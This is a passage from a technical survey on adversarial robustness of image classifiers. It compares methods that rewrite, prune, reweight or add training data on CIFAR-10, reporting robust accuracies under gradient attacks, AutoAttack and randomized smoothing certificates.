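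Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the CIFAR-10 images that they had designed with the kernel. A simple convolutional network withstood a gradient attack on 67.0% of test images, more than twice the figure for the same architecture with adversarial training. They also trained the same networks on a robust dataset that they built with Ilyas and colleagues' method, and attacked everything again with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. Each cell gives accuracy under the gradient attack and then under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

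| Network | Images designed with a kernel | Images made from a robust network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 67.0%, 0.0% | 52.9%, 0.0% | 31.5%, 26.2% |
| AlexNet | 49.1%, 0.9% | 25.6%, 0.0% | 24.4%, 19.0% |
| VGG11 | 53.2%, 0.3% | 34.6%, 0.4% | 24.9%, 24.1% |
| ResNet20 | 0.2%, 0.0% | 7.4%, 0.0% | 39.2%, 35.4% |

Nearly all the apparent robustness from rewritten images disappeared, while most of the robustness from adversarial training remained. The networks trained on rewritten images had become extremely confident in almost every prediction. This made the loss so flat around correctly classified images that its gradient almost vanished, and the gradient attack could not find the adversarial examples that still existed. On the simple network, accuracy under the gradient attack began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the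 training loss had already reached zero.

The kernel classifiers have vanishing gradients too, and Tsilivis and colleagues report only gradient attacks on them. The robust accuracies they report, 36.3% and 76.6%, are therefore upper limits, and the true values may be much lower. Branch and bound, which computes the range of a Gaussian process's predictions around an input, would avoid this problem but would be very slow on full-size images.

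### Why the robustness does not carry over

Some robustness survives at smaller radii. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet50 trained on a robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. The attack aimed for one particular wrong label, so an attack that accepts any wrong label could lower these figures.

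Crawford and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because each network trained on a robust dataset has its own accidental weaknesses. They checked whether an adversarial example for one network also changed the average prediction of four others, trained on the same images from different starting weights. At 8/255, only about 10% of the successful attacks left that average almost unchanged, so most attacks used patterns that all the networks had learned from the rewritten images.

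Crawford and colleagues then repeated Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, replacing the original robust network with the network trained on the robust dataset. The resulting images looked like their random starting images, as they do when the procedure uses an ordinary network, so non-robust features had returned. They conclude that a dataset alone does not determine which features a network learns, because features also depend on how the network processes its inputs. This is also a problem for a closest-pair bound for networks, since the images alone do not determine the distances that matter.

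Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found a similar failure with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels. Networks trained this way on robust features were mostly not robust under AutoAttack.

### A provably good move that reduces the separation

*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a small model in which moving training examples provably works. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (−1 or +1) with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features, which are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of $\mu$ times the label. With $p = 0.97$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.04$, a linear support vector machine trained on this distribution gets more than 99% of inputs right, because the many weak features add up to a reliable signal. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.08,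 accuracy falls below 0.2%.

The best rewritten dataset sets all the weak features to 1 and leaves the strong feature and the labels unchanged. A constant carries no information about the label, so the classifier gives the weak features no weight. The classifier is then at least 97% accurate on the original inputs, with or without an attack, for any ℓ∞ radius below 1.

This edit moves examples with different labels closer together, whereas the closest-pair bound improves when they are farther apart. Before the edit, two examples with different labels are typically about 140 apart in Euclidean distance. Afterwards, most such pairs are 2 apart, and the separation is zero because the 3% of examples whose strong feature contradicts their label coincide with examples of the other class. The conflict graph and the optimal-transport limit for the training set also get worse. These measures all depend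 on distances that weight every feature equally, but the edit helps by stopping the classifier from using features that an attacker can easily reverse.

For images, Wu and colleagues use an algorithm much like the kernel method, but with an actual neural network. It trains the network for one step on the rewritten images, attacks the original images, and then changes the rewritten ones to reduce the loss on the attacked originals. They evaluated the resulting dataset by fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-18 on it. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.7% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 26.8% at 4/255, compared with 6.3% and 0.02% when fine-tuned on the original images. Fine-tuning on Ilyas and colleagues' published dataset gave 36.4% and 14.6%.

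A simpler method achieves much of this gain. When Wu and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier once and trained on the perturbed images with their correct labels, accuracy at 2/255 was 48.2%. Creating the dataset for their own method took about two hours and fine-tuning on it took at most ten minutes, compared with more than a day for adversarial training on the same hardware. But those two hours are spent largely on attacking a network and correcting for the damage, so the method still involves adversarial training, now as part of preparing the data.

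### Small synthetic training sets

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. A 2025 survey, *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), still described adversarial robustness as a relatively underexplored part of the field, but several methods now aim for it:

- GUARD, from *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024), adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss, so that the loss rises less sharply when an attacker changes an image.
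- MAT, from Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, adversarially trains a network on the full dataset and records its weights along the way. It then adjusts the synthetic images until ordinary training on them moves a network's weights along a similar path.
- ROME, from Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ROME is Forged in Adversity*, makes the features of normal and perturbed synthetic images match, with the help of an already robust model.
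- C²R, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, concentrates on the images that an attack comes closest to flipping, and pushes the features of different classes apart.

MAT works only with smoothed weights. With ten images per class, matching the unsmoothed weight trajectory of adversarial training gave 4.8% accuracy under attack, slightly less than the 5.6% from ordinary distillation, because the weights change too abruptly for a hundred images to reproduce. Using a running average of the weights raised accuracy under attack to 11.9%.

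The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under a gradient attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. MTT is an ordinary distillation method that also matches weights. The figures for MTT and MAT come from Lai and colleagues, and those for ROME and C²R come from Li and colleagues, so small differences between the two pairs mean little.

| Images per class | MTT | MAT | ROME | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
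| 1 | 38.6%, 6.5% | 36.0%, 14.3% | 33.3%, 12.9% | 35.0%, 14.3% |
| 10 | 54.0%, 3.7% | 53.0%, 11.9% | 47.9%, 3.6% | 48.3%, 6.8% |
| 50 | 62.7%, 2.0% | 62.9%, 10.7% | 60.2%, 3.7% | 64.7%, 4.9% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that gives every image the same label has a robust accuracy of 10% at any radius. With 50 images per class, MAT is barely above 10% and the other methods are well below it. At 8/255, the usual radius, C²R drops to 2.6%.

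The methods look better at 2/255, where C²R reaches 27.0% with 50 images per class, against 20.9% for ROME. Under AutoAttack at that radius, C²R reaches 22.5%, but D⁴M, a distillation method with no robustness objective, reaches 21.8% and is five percentage points more accurate on unperturbed images. D⁴M is ahead at 1/255 and 3/255.

More synthetic images make these networks more accurate but often less robust. Li and colleagues attribute the decline in robustness to denser data, which brings examples of different classes closer together near the decision boundary. This agrees with the closest-pair bound, which additional examples can never improve. Another possible explanation is that a network trained on only ten images has learned so little that its predictions hardly respond to the image, so small changes to the image rarely alter them.

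### What the methods minimise

None of these methods uses a proven bound on robust error as its objective. Ilyas and colleagues match features, and MAT matches weights. Tsilivis and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, minimise the loss under a gradient attack. A dataset can lower that loss by making the network more robust or by making the attack fail, and the kernel-designed images made the attack fail. A valid bound on robust error covers every allowed perturbation, so making one attack fail does not lower it.

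GUARD's penalty has some connection to theory, since low curvature limits how far the loss can rise above a straight-line estimate. But it measures curvature only along the loss gradient, so it guarantees nothing about other directions. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers a linear classifier on one artificial distribution and gives no guarantee for the networks they train.

C²R comes with a short margin analysis. An image's robust margin is the smallest lead that the correct class can have over its closest rival after any allowed perturbation, and the image is safe if this lead is positive. Li and colleagues show that reducing the largest value of

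$$\max(0,\; 1 - \text{robust margin})$$

over the training images is the same as raising the smallest margin. That is correct, but robust error depends on how many margins are negative. If 400 of 1,000 images have negative margins, raising the lowest from −3 to −2 leaves the robust error at 40%. In practice, C²R also estimates each margin with an attack, which can only overestimate it.

For a kernel classifier, a designer could minimise a real guarantee. With a Gaussian kernel of width $\ell$, the predicted mean is a sum of bumps with weights $\alpha_i$, and no bump is steeper than $0.61\,|\alpha_i|/\ell$. An attacker with ℓ2 radius $r$ can therefore change the score by at most

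$$\frac{0.61\, r}{\ell} \sum_i |\alpha_i|.$$

The weights are an explicit function of the training images, so an optimiser could move the images to reduce this sum along with the ordinary loss. With 40,000 images the bound would probably be very loose, because it adds up slopes that occur in different places and partly cancel. It could be useful with a few dozen images, but it would still cover only the kernel classifier, not an ordinary network trained on the same images.

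## Removing and reweighting examples in adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the training set as it is and perturbs each image afresh whenever it comes up in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le r} \; \text{loss}\bigl(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\bigr).$$

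Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $r$ is the perturbation radius. The inner maximum is each training example's loss under its most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimum is over the weights, which are chosen to keep the average of these losses low. The objective does not include distances between examples, but a designer can still edit the data by dropping or reweighting terms in the sum. Researchers have tried many rules for doing so.

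### The training loop

Finding the inner maximum exactly is too slow for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual repeated gradient attack. A typical loop for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images and add a little random noise to each.
2. Move every pixel by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the current network's loss.
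3. Wherever a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually ten times in all.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels.
6. Throw the perturbed images away and draw the next batch.

Each attack step needs its own gradient calculation, so one weight update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Much of the work on selecting examples aims to reduce this computation.

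The adversarial training loop also moves examples of opposite classes closer together, although the closest-pair bound implies that they should be farther apart. On CIFAR-10, perturbing both examples in the closest opposite-class pair can shrink their separation from 0.212 to 0.150, but the network trains on harder inputs.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train for a long time without harm. In adversarial training, the robust error on test images starts to rise after a certain point, even though the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) documented this effect, known as robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, stopping early lowered robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

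The drop in robust accuracy late in training can be larger for ℓ∞ attacks. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), a wide residual network withstood a 20-step attack on 52.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at its best point in training and on 46.7% at the end. Its accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changed. Engineers therefore track robust accuracy on held-out images and keep the best version of the network. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), training on 20 million generated images made early stopping nearly unnecessary.

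Robust overfitting complicates any test of a data edit. If one compares networks at the end of training, an edit can appear to improve robustness by several points when it has only prevented a decline that early stopping would have prevented without the edit.

Researchers also disagree about which examples cause it. One explanation is that easy examples come to dominate training, so the network learns too little from hard ones. Another is that the hard examples cause it. The two explanations call for opposite changes to the training data.

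### Removing the examples that are hardest to learn

In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) blame hard examples for problems in adversarial training. They score each training image by its learning stability, the share of training epochs in which the network labels the attacked image correctly. An image labeled correctly in 40 of 160 epochs scores 0.25. To rank the CIFAR-10 images, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 ten times and averaged the rankings.

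They then removed images from the bottom of the ranking, trained again from scratch with early stopping, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Removing 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet in this way lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it much more. On CIFAR-10, removing only the lowest-ranked images raised robust accuracy slightly.

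Robust overfitting also disappeared on CIFAR-10 once they removed about 30% of the images for plain adversarial training, or about 50% for TRADES. It persisted when they removed images at random, so having fewer images was not why it disappeared.

Dong and colleagues do not recommend removing the worst-ranked examples as a defence. Removal lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, because ordinary accuracy depends on many of the same hard examples. The gain in robustness also depends on network size. In a test with wide residual networks, removing the worst 20% made the shallower ones more robust, but the benefit shrank with depth, and removal made the largest less robust. Removal also does not save computing time, since the ranking alone takes ten full training runs.

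The low-ranked images look ambiguous to people, but most do not seem to be mislabelled. Dong and colleagues suspect that the regions an attacker can reach from low-ranked images of different classes may overlap. This cannot explain why the images are hard for the network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because no two training images of different classes are close enough in pixel space for those regions to overlap.

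### Giving more weight to examples near the boundary

GAIRAT, the method that *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* introduced, does the reverse. Its premise is that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. It counts the attack steps during which an image keeps its correct label. If this count is $\kappa$ out of $K$ steps, the image's weight is

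$$w = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 + \tanh\bigl(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting that shifts the curve. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that is wrong from the start has a weight of almost 1, one that holds out for five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has 0.00005. GAIRAT rescales the weights within each batch, and begins using them only after an initial period of ordinary adversarial training.

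On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, the wide network's best accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 52.0% to 57.8%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell by just over one percentage point. The apparent gain was large, but tests with other attacks soon reversed it.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's output scores by ten while computing the attack. The highest score stays the highest, so the classifier's decisions do not change, but the gradient that the attack follows does. Dong and colleagues ran a separate comparison that included attacks without gradients. All figures are accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10:

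| Source | Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitaj and colleagues | 20 steps | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Hitaj and colleagues | 20 steps, scores multiplied by ten | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 steps | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | 1,000 steps | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 56.2% | 42.0% |
| Dong and colleagues | AutoAttack | 48.1% | 32.3% |

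Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT is almost 16 points worse than the method it was meant to improve. A thousand attack steps did not reveal this weakness, so running the same attack for longer is a poor check. The likely reason for the weakness is that GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images that survive the training attack, so training does little to protect them from a different attack. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks.

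MART, another method that gives more weight to images the network is unsure about, had a milder version of the same problem. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it beat TRADES by 1.3 points against a ten-step attack but lost to it by 2.0 points against AutoAttack.

### Selecting examples to save computing time

More recent methods mostly try to match full adversarial training with less computation. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) attacks only a quarter of each batch and trains on the other images unperturbed. It samples the images to attack with probability inversely proportional to the size of the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score.

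With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Ye and colleagues' method withstood a 40-step attack on 40.3% of test images, compared with 38.0% for full adversarial training and 30.2% for attacking a random quarter. The choice of images clearly matters at this budget. However, the two-point lead over full adversarial training does not show that selection beats a well-tuned version, because that baseline is weak. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 51.0% under a 1,000-step attack. Training time fell by 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, although Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction. Their results tables also include only gradient attacks, the same limitation that produced GAIRAT's apparent gain.

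Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object that a margin describes the network at a single point. They prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and small loss at an input while its scores change arbitrarily fast nearby. They instead make an altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of each image, for example by mirroring it or erasing a patch, and compute

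$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. The method attacks the 20–30% of each batch with the highest values. Across four image datasets, Asante and colleagues report robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of the methods they compare it with, in less training time.

The score is at most the local Lipschitz constant if the altered copy lies within the neighbourhood on which that constant is defined. Mirroring a photograph usually changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so the theorem seldom applies for this attacker. The score may still be a useful guide, but it measures how the network responds to large changes in one direction, whereas an attacker looks for a small change in the worst direction.

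Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, shrink the dataset before robust training begins. They train one ordinary network and record how steeply the loss at each training image changes with its pixels, averaged over all epochs. They keep the images with the lowest averages, which tend to be typical examples of their class and far from the boundary. The next table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 after training with TRADES:

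| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, easiest | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 19.9% | 14.1% |
| 40% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, easy images do better than random ones in every row. A random 60% of CIFAR-10 does better than the easiest 40%, so the number of images matters more there than which ones are chosen. On CIFAR-100, the easiest 40% do better than a random 60%. With 40% of ImageNet-100 at a radius of 4/255, random images do better than easy ones, 52.8% against 51.7%. The tables show how to choose a subset, but they have no row for the full training sets, so we can't tell from them whether using a subset reduces robustness.

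Ramesh and colleagues also compared their fixed subset with one that a rival method reselected every 20 epochs. With 20% of the images, the reselected subset did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (40.3%) but much worse on CIFAR-100 (12.7%).

### Why the studies disagree

| Method | Signal | Examples it favours | Treatment of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | How often the label is right under attack during training | Far from the boundary | Leave the training set |
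| GAIRAT | Attack steps before the label flips | Near the boundary or misclassified | Keep almost no weight |
| Ye and colleagues | Size of the margin | Near the boundary, on either side | Stay in training unperturbed |
| Asante and colleagues | Change in scores when the image is altered | Where scores change fast | Stay in training unperturbed |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Steepness of the loss during training | Far from the boundary | Leave the training set |

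Part of the disagreement comes from the attacks used for evaluation. Of the two methods that favour images near the boundary, GAIRAT lost its advantage under AutoAttack, and Ye and colleagues give no AutoAttack figures. Dong and colleagues found that a network does not need its hardest images, and this result held up under AutoAttack.

"Near the boundary" also means different things in these methods. Ye and colleagues use the margin's absolute value, so an image that the network gets badly wrong is as unlikely to be attacked as one it gets easily right. GAIRAT gives badly misclassified images the highest weight. Dong and colleagues' lowest-ranked images are mostly ones the network gets wrong under attack throughout training. Their advice therefore conflicts directly with GAIRAT's weighting, but much less with the method of Ye and colleagues, who concentrate on images close to the boundary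 on either side.

Removing an image is also a more drastic change than leaving it unperturbed, since the network still learns something about the class from an unperturbed image. The right choice probably depends on the network's capacity. A small network may not be able to fit both the ambiguous images and the rest, while the largest network in Dong and colleagues' test did better when trained on all the images.

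Unlike the bounds, all five signals come from a network's behaviour, and none uses the distance between two training examples. The difference is large in practice. At 8/255, adversarial pruning would delete nothing from CIFAR-10, whereas Dong and colleagues deleted 20,000 of its 50,000 images with little loss of robustness.

Yet Dong and colleagues found similar rankings across architectures and training methods, and Ramesh and colleagues found similar scores for a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18. Something about the images themselves makes them hard, and pixel distance does not capture it. In Ramesh and colleagues' plots of learned features, hard images sit at the edges of their class and mix with other classes. Dropping them may therefore resemble pruning in feature space, but a designer needs a trained network to find them, and the result has no guarantee.

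### The effect of a single example

The direct way to find out what one training example contributes is to remove it and train again. At Ye and colleagues' 256 minutes per run, doing this for every CIFAR-10 image would take about 24 years on the same hardware. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which estimates the effect of changing an example's weight by a tiny amount. For a training example $z$, the estimated rise in the loss on a test input after removing $z$ is

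$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}(z),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. To estimate an effect on robustness, one would use the loss on an attacked test input. In adversarial training, the perturbed training images also change as the weights change, so $H$ has to account for this too.

These influence estimates are unreliable even without an attacker. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of deleting or reweighting examples. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) tested whether two examples would keep the same order of influence under small changes to the training data, and a simple Euclidean analysis could not certify this for any pair. A designer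 who deleted the images with the worst estimated influence would still have to retrain the classifier to learn whether the deletion helped.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a related quantity, the fewest training labels that someone must flip so that a linear classifier can fit all the labels and give a chosen test input a chosen label. This is robustness to tampering with the training set, and the test input stays unchanged. In one case, flipping two labels among about 1,400 handwritten digits was enough to get a zero classified as a four.

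Finding the smallest number of training labels that must change for a test input to get the wanted label is NP-complete, so the paper computes a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the test input with the wanted label, training a classifier, and counting the original training labels it gets wrong. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels to more than 30%.

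A high number is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the count includes training examples that the classifier would have misclassified anyway. A low number does not guarantee a successful attack, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist, not that training find it. On the digits, flipping the labels and retraining produced the wanted prediction only 17% of the time.

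Gupta and colleagues also cleaned each dataset with a nearest-neighbour method and then recomputed the upper bound. Its average rose on two of the 15 datasets and fell on the other 13. They suggest that the bound may have little to do with which examples are neighbours. Cleaning a dataset by distance can evidently make a linear classifier's predictions easier to overturn.

### How dropping hard examples can inflate a robustness score

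Randomized smoothing is a way to obtain certificates for large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability $p_A$ of at least one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a label that wins on 90% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that wins on 99% has 1.16. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a version that also uses the runner-up's probability and can sometimes certify a label with less than half the votes.

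Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so practitioners classify many noisy copies, typically 100,000, and use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$.

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified test inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same label can have an arbitrarily large average, given enough noisy copies of each input. Because its output never changes, every input that belongs to the class it predicts gets the maximum radius.

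They compare such a constant classifier, which is wrong on half of all inputs, with one that gets 90% of the noisy copies of every input right. The two classes are equally common and $\sigma = 1$. By this measure, the constant classifier is more robust with 50 copies per input (0.565 to 0.544), slightly less robust with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and more robust again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). It stays ahead for any larger number of copies.

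This follows from the formula for $R$. At $\sigma = 1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an input's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising $p_A$ from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect on the average, because an input with $p_A$ below one half adds nothing to it. The easiest way to raise the average is therefore to increase $p_A$ on inputs where it is already high.

Sun and colleagues tested this by editing the training data. Their starting point was Gaussian training, which trains an ordinary network on noisy images. For $\sigma = 1$ on CIFAR-10, they trained for 60 of 150 epochs and then discarded every training image that the network got right on fewer than 40% of its noisy copies. This removed 42% of the images, and the number of training steps stayed the same. In the full method they also sampled images with larger certified radii more often and searched for noise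 that would fool the network on easy images. CAT-RS is the strongest earlier method in their comparison. The last four columns give the share of test images that are correct with a certificate of at least the stated radius:

| Training at $\sigma = 1$ | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
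| Gaussian, hard images discarded | 0.665 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% | 12.6% |
| Full method | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |

On its own, discarding hard images raised the average certified radius by a quarter, although the classifier got fewer test images right. The full method had the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, but at $\sigma = 1$ its classifier got 58% of test images wrong before any attack. The method does improve results at large radii, but the gains come from images that were already fairly robust, while more of the hard images end up with no certificate.

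Discarding hard examples does less harm when there is less noise. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it removed only 9% of the training images. Discarding alone left accuracy at radius 0 almost unchanged (81.2%, compared with 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. Removing hard examples can therefore be a reasonable edit, but the average certified radius cannot distinguish this case from one in which the classifier no longer classifies many inputs correctly.

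Earlier methods had also shifted training toward easy images, without discarding any. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each training image influences the weights at $\sigma = 0.5$. Easy images had 0.45 times as much influence as difficult ones in Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as much in CAT-RS. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the network and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on the average certified radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

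Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of $p_A$ across test inputs. A designer with a particular attacker in mind would naturally use certified accuracy at that attacker's radius. This metric counts each test image once, so a very large certificate on one image cannot make up for a missing certificate on another.

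## Adding data: what the most robust classifiers are trained on

The biggest improvements in robustness on CIFAR-10 have come from adding images rather than dropping or reweighting existing ones. Adversarial training on the original 50,000 images reaches a robust accuracy of about 55% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best networks, which also train on tens or hundreds of millions of artificial images, reach about 75%.

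### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a simple model with two equally common classes. Each input has $d$ features with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The class means are opposite vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical feature averages about +1 in one class and −1 in the other.

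If $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, a learner can reach 99% ordinary accuracy from a single training example by multiplying the example by its label and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with radius $r$, averaging on the order of $r^2\sqrt{d}$ such products is enough for 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than about $r^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learner has an expected robust error of almost 50%, whatever type of classifier it uses. For a fixed radius, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a factor of $\log d$.

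Take 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, with class means of exactly ±1, a noise level of 5 and a radius of 0.25. The averaging classifier then typically has these errors:

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always give the same label) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 1% |

The first example widens the gap between the two errors from zero to about 50 percentage points, and later examples close it. More data can also do lasting harm. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) cite a result by Min, Chen and Karbasi that the test loss of a robustly trained linear classifier on Gaussian data can rise as the training set grows.

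The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value needs only one, because rounding undoes the attack. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network brought its robust accuracy close to the best of the time at a radius of 0.1.

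No such shortcut is known for CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set under attack but classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, compared with about 87% without one. On SVHN, robust accuracy kept improving with more training data after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

### A task that needs exponentially many examples

Prach and Lampert constructed tasks with a much larger penalty. All but one of the features are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them, equivalent to a lookup table with random entries. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number. A linear classifier that uses only this feature is always right, but an attacker can set the feature to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the lookup table, and each training example contains just one entry.

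With 23 features and 50,000 training examples, every learner's robust accuracy averages less than 51% over all possible tables, because the table has about 4.2 million entries and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. A classifier built from the full table would be robust to any change smaller than 1.

The separation of the training set does not reveal this problem. Inputs with different labels differ in at least one of the large features, so they are at least 2 apart. At any radius below 1, the conflict graph is therefore empty and the optimal-transport limit is zero. The separation is typically about 3.5 in a random sample of 100 examples and 2 in the complete table. With ε fixed, the closest-pair bound is therefore better for the sample than for the complete table, even though the sample is far too small to learn from and a nearest-neighbour classifier using the complete table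 would be perfectly robust.

Exponentially many examples are also enough. Suppose all features lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at ℓ∞ radius $r$. Prach and Lampert proved that one-nearest-neighbour then reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius $r/2$ with

$$37\,\lceil 1/r \rceil^{d}$$

training examples. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is about $10^{4625}$. The theorem holds for every distribution that admits a robust classifier, and for images it is useless as a guide to how much data to collect.

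### How robustness grows with CIFAR-10

Real images are far easier than this worst case, though still demanding. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This property certifies that no ℓ2 change of length $r$ can alter the predicted label if the correct class's score leads every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}\,r$. At their radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the lead must exceed 0.2.

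When classifiers were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with the same total computation, each doubling of the training set raised the share of test images with a correct, certified label by about five percentage points, up to about 62% with all 50,000 images. Additional computation without additional images helped much less. With long enough training, a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one performed about equally well, although convolutional networks have a large advantage in ordinary image classification.

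The networks had enough capacity to be robust. When trained without the usual random cropping and flipping of images, they could classify almost every training image correctly with a certificate of robustness, even at much larger radii, but they failed on new images.

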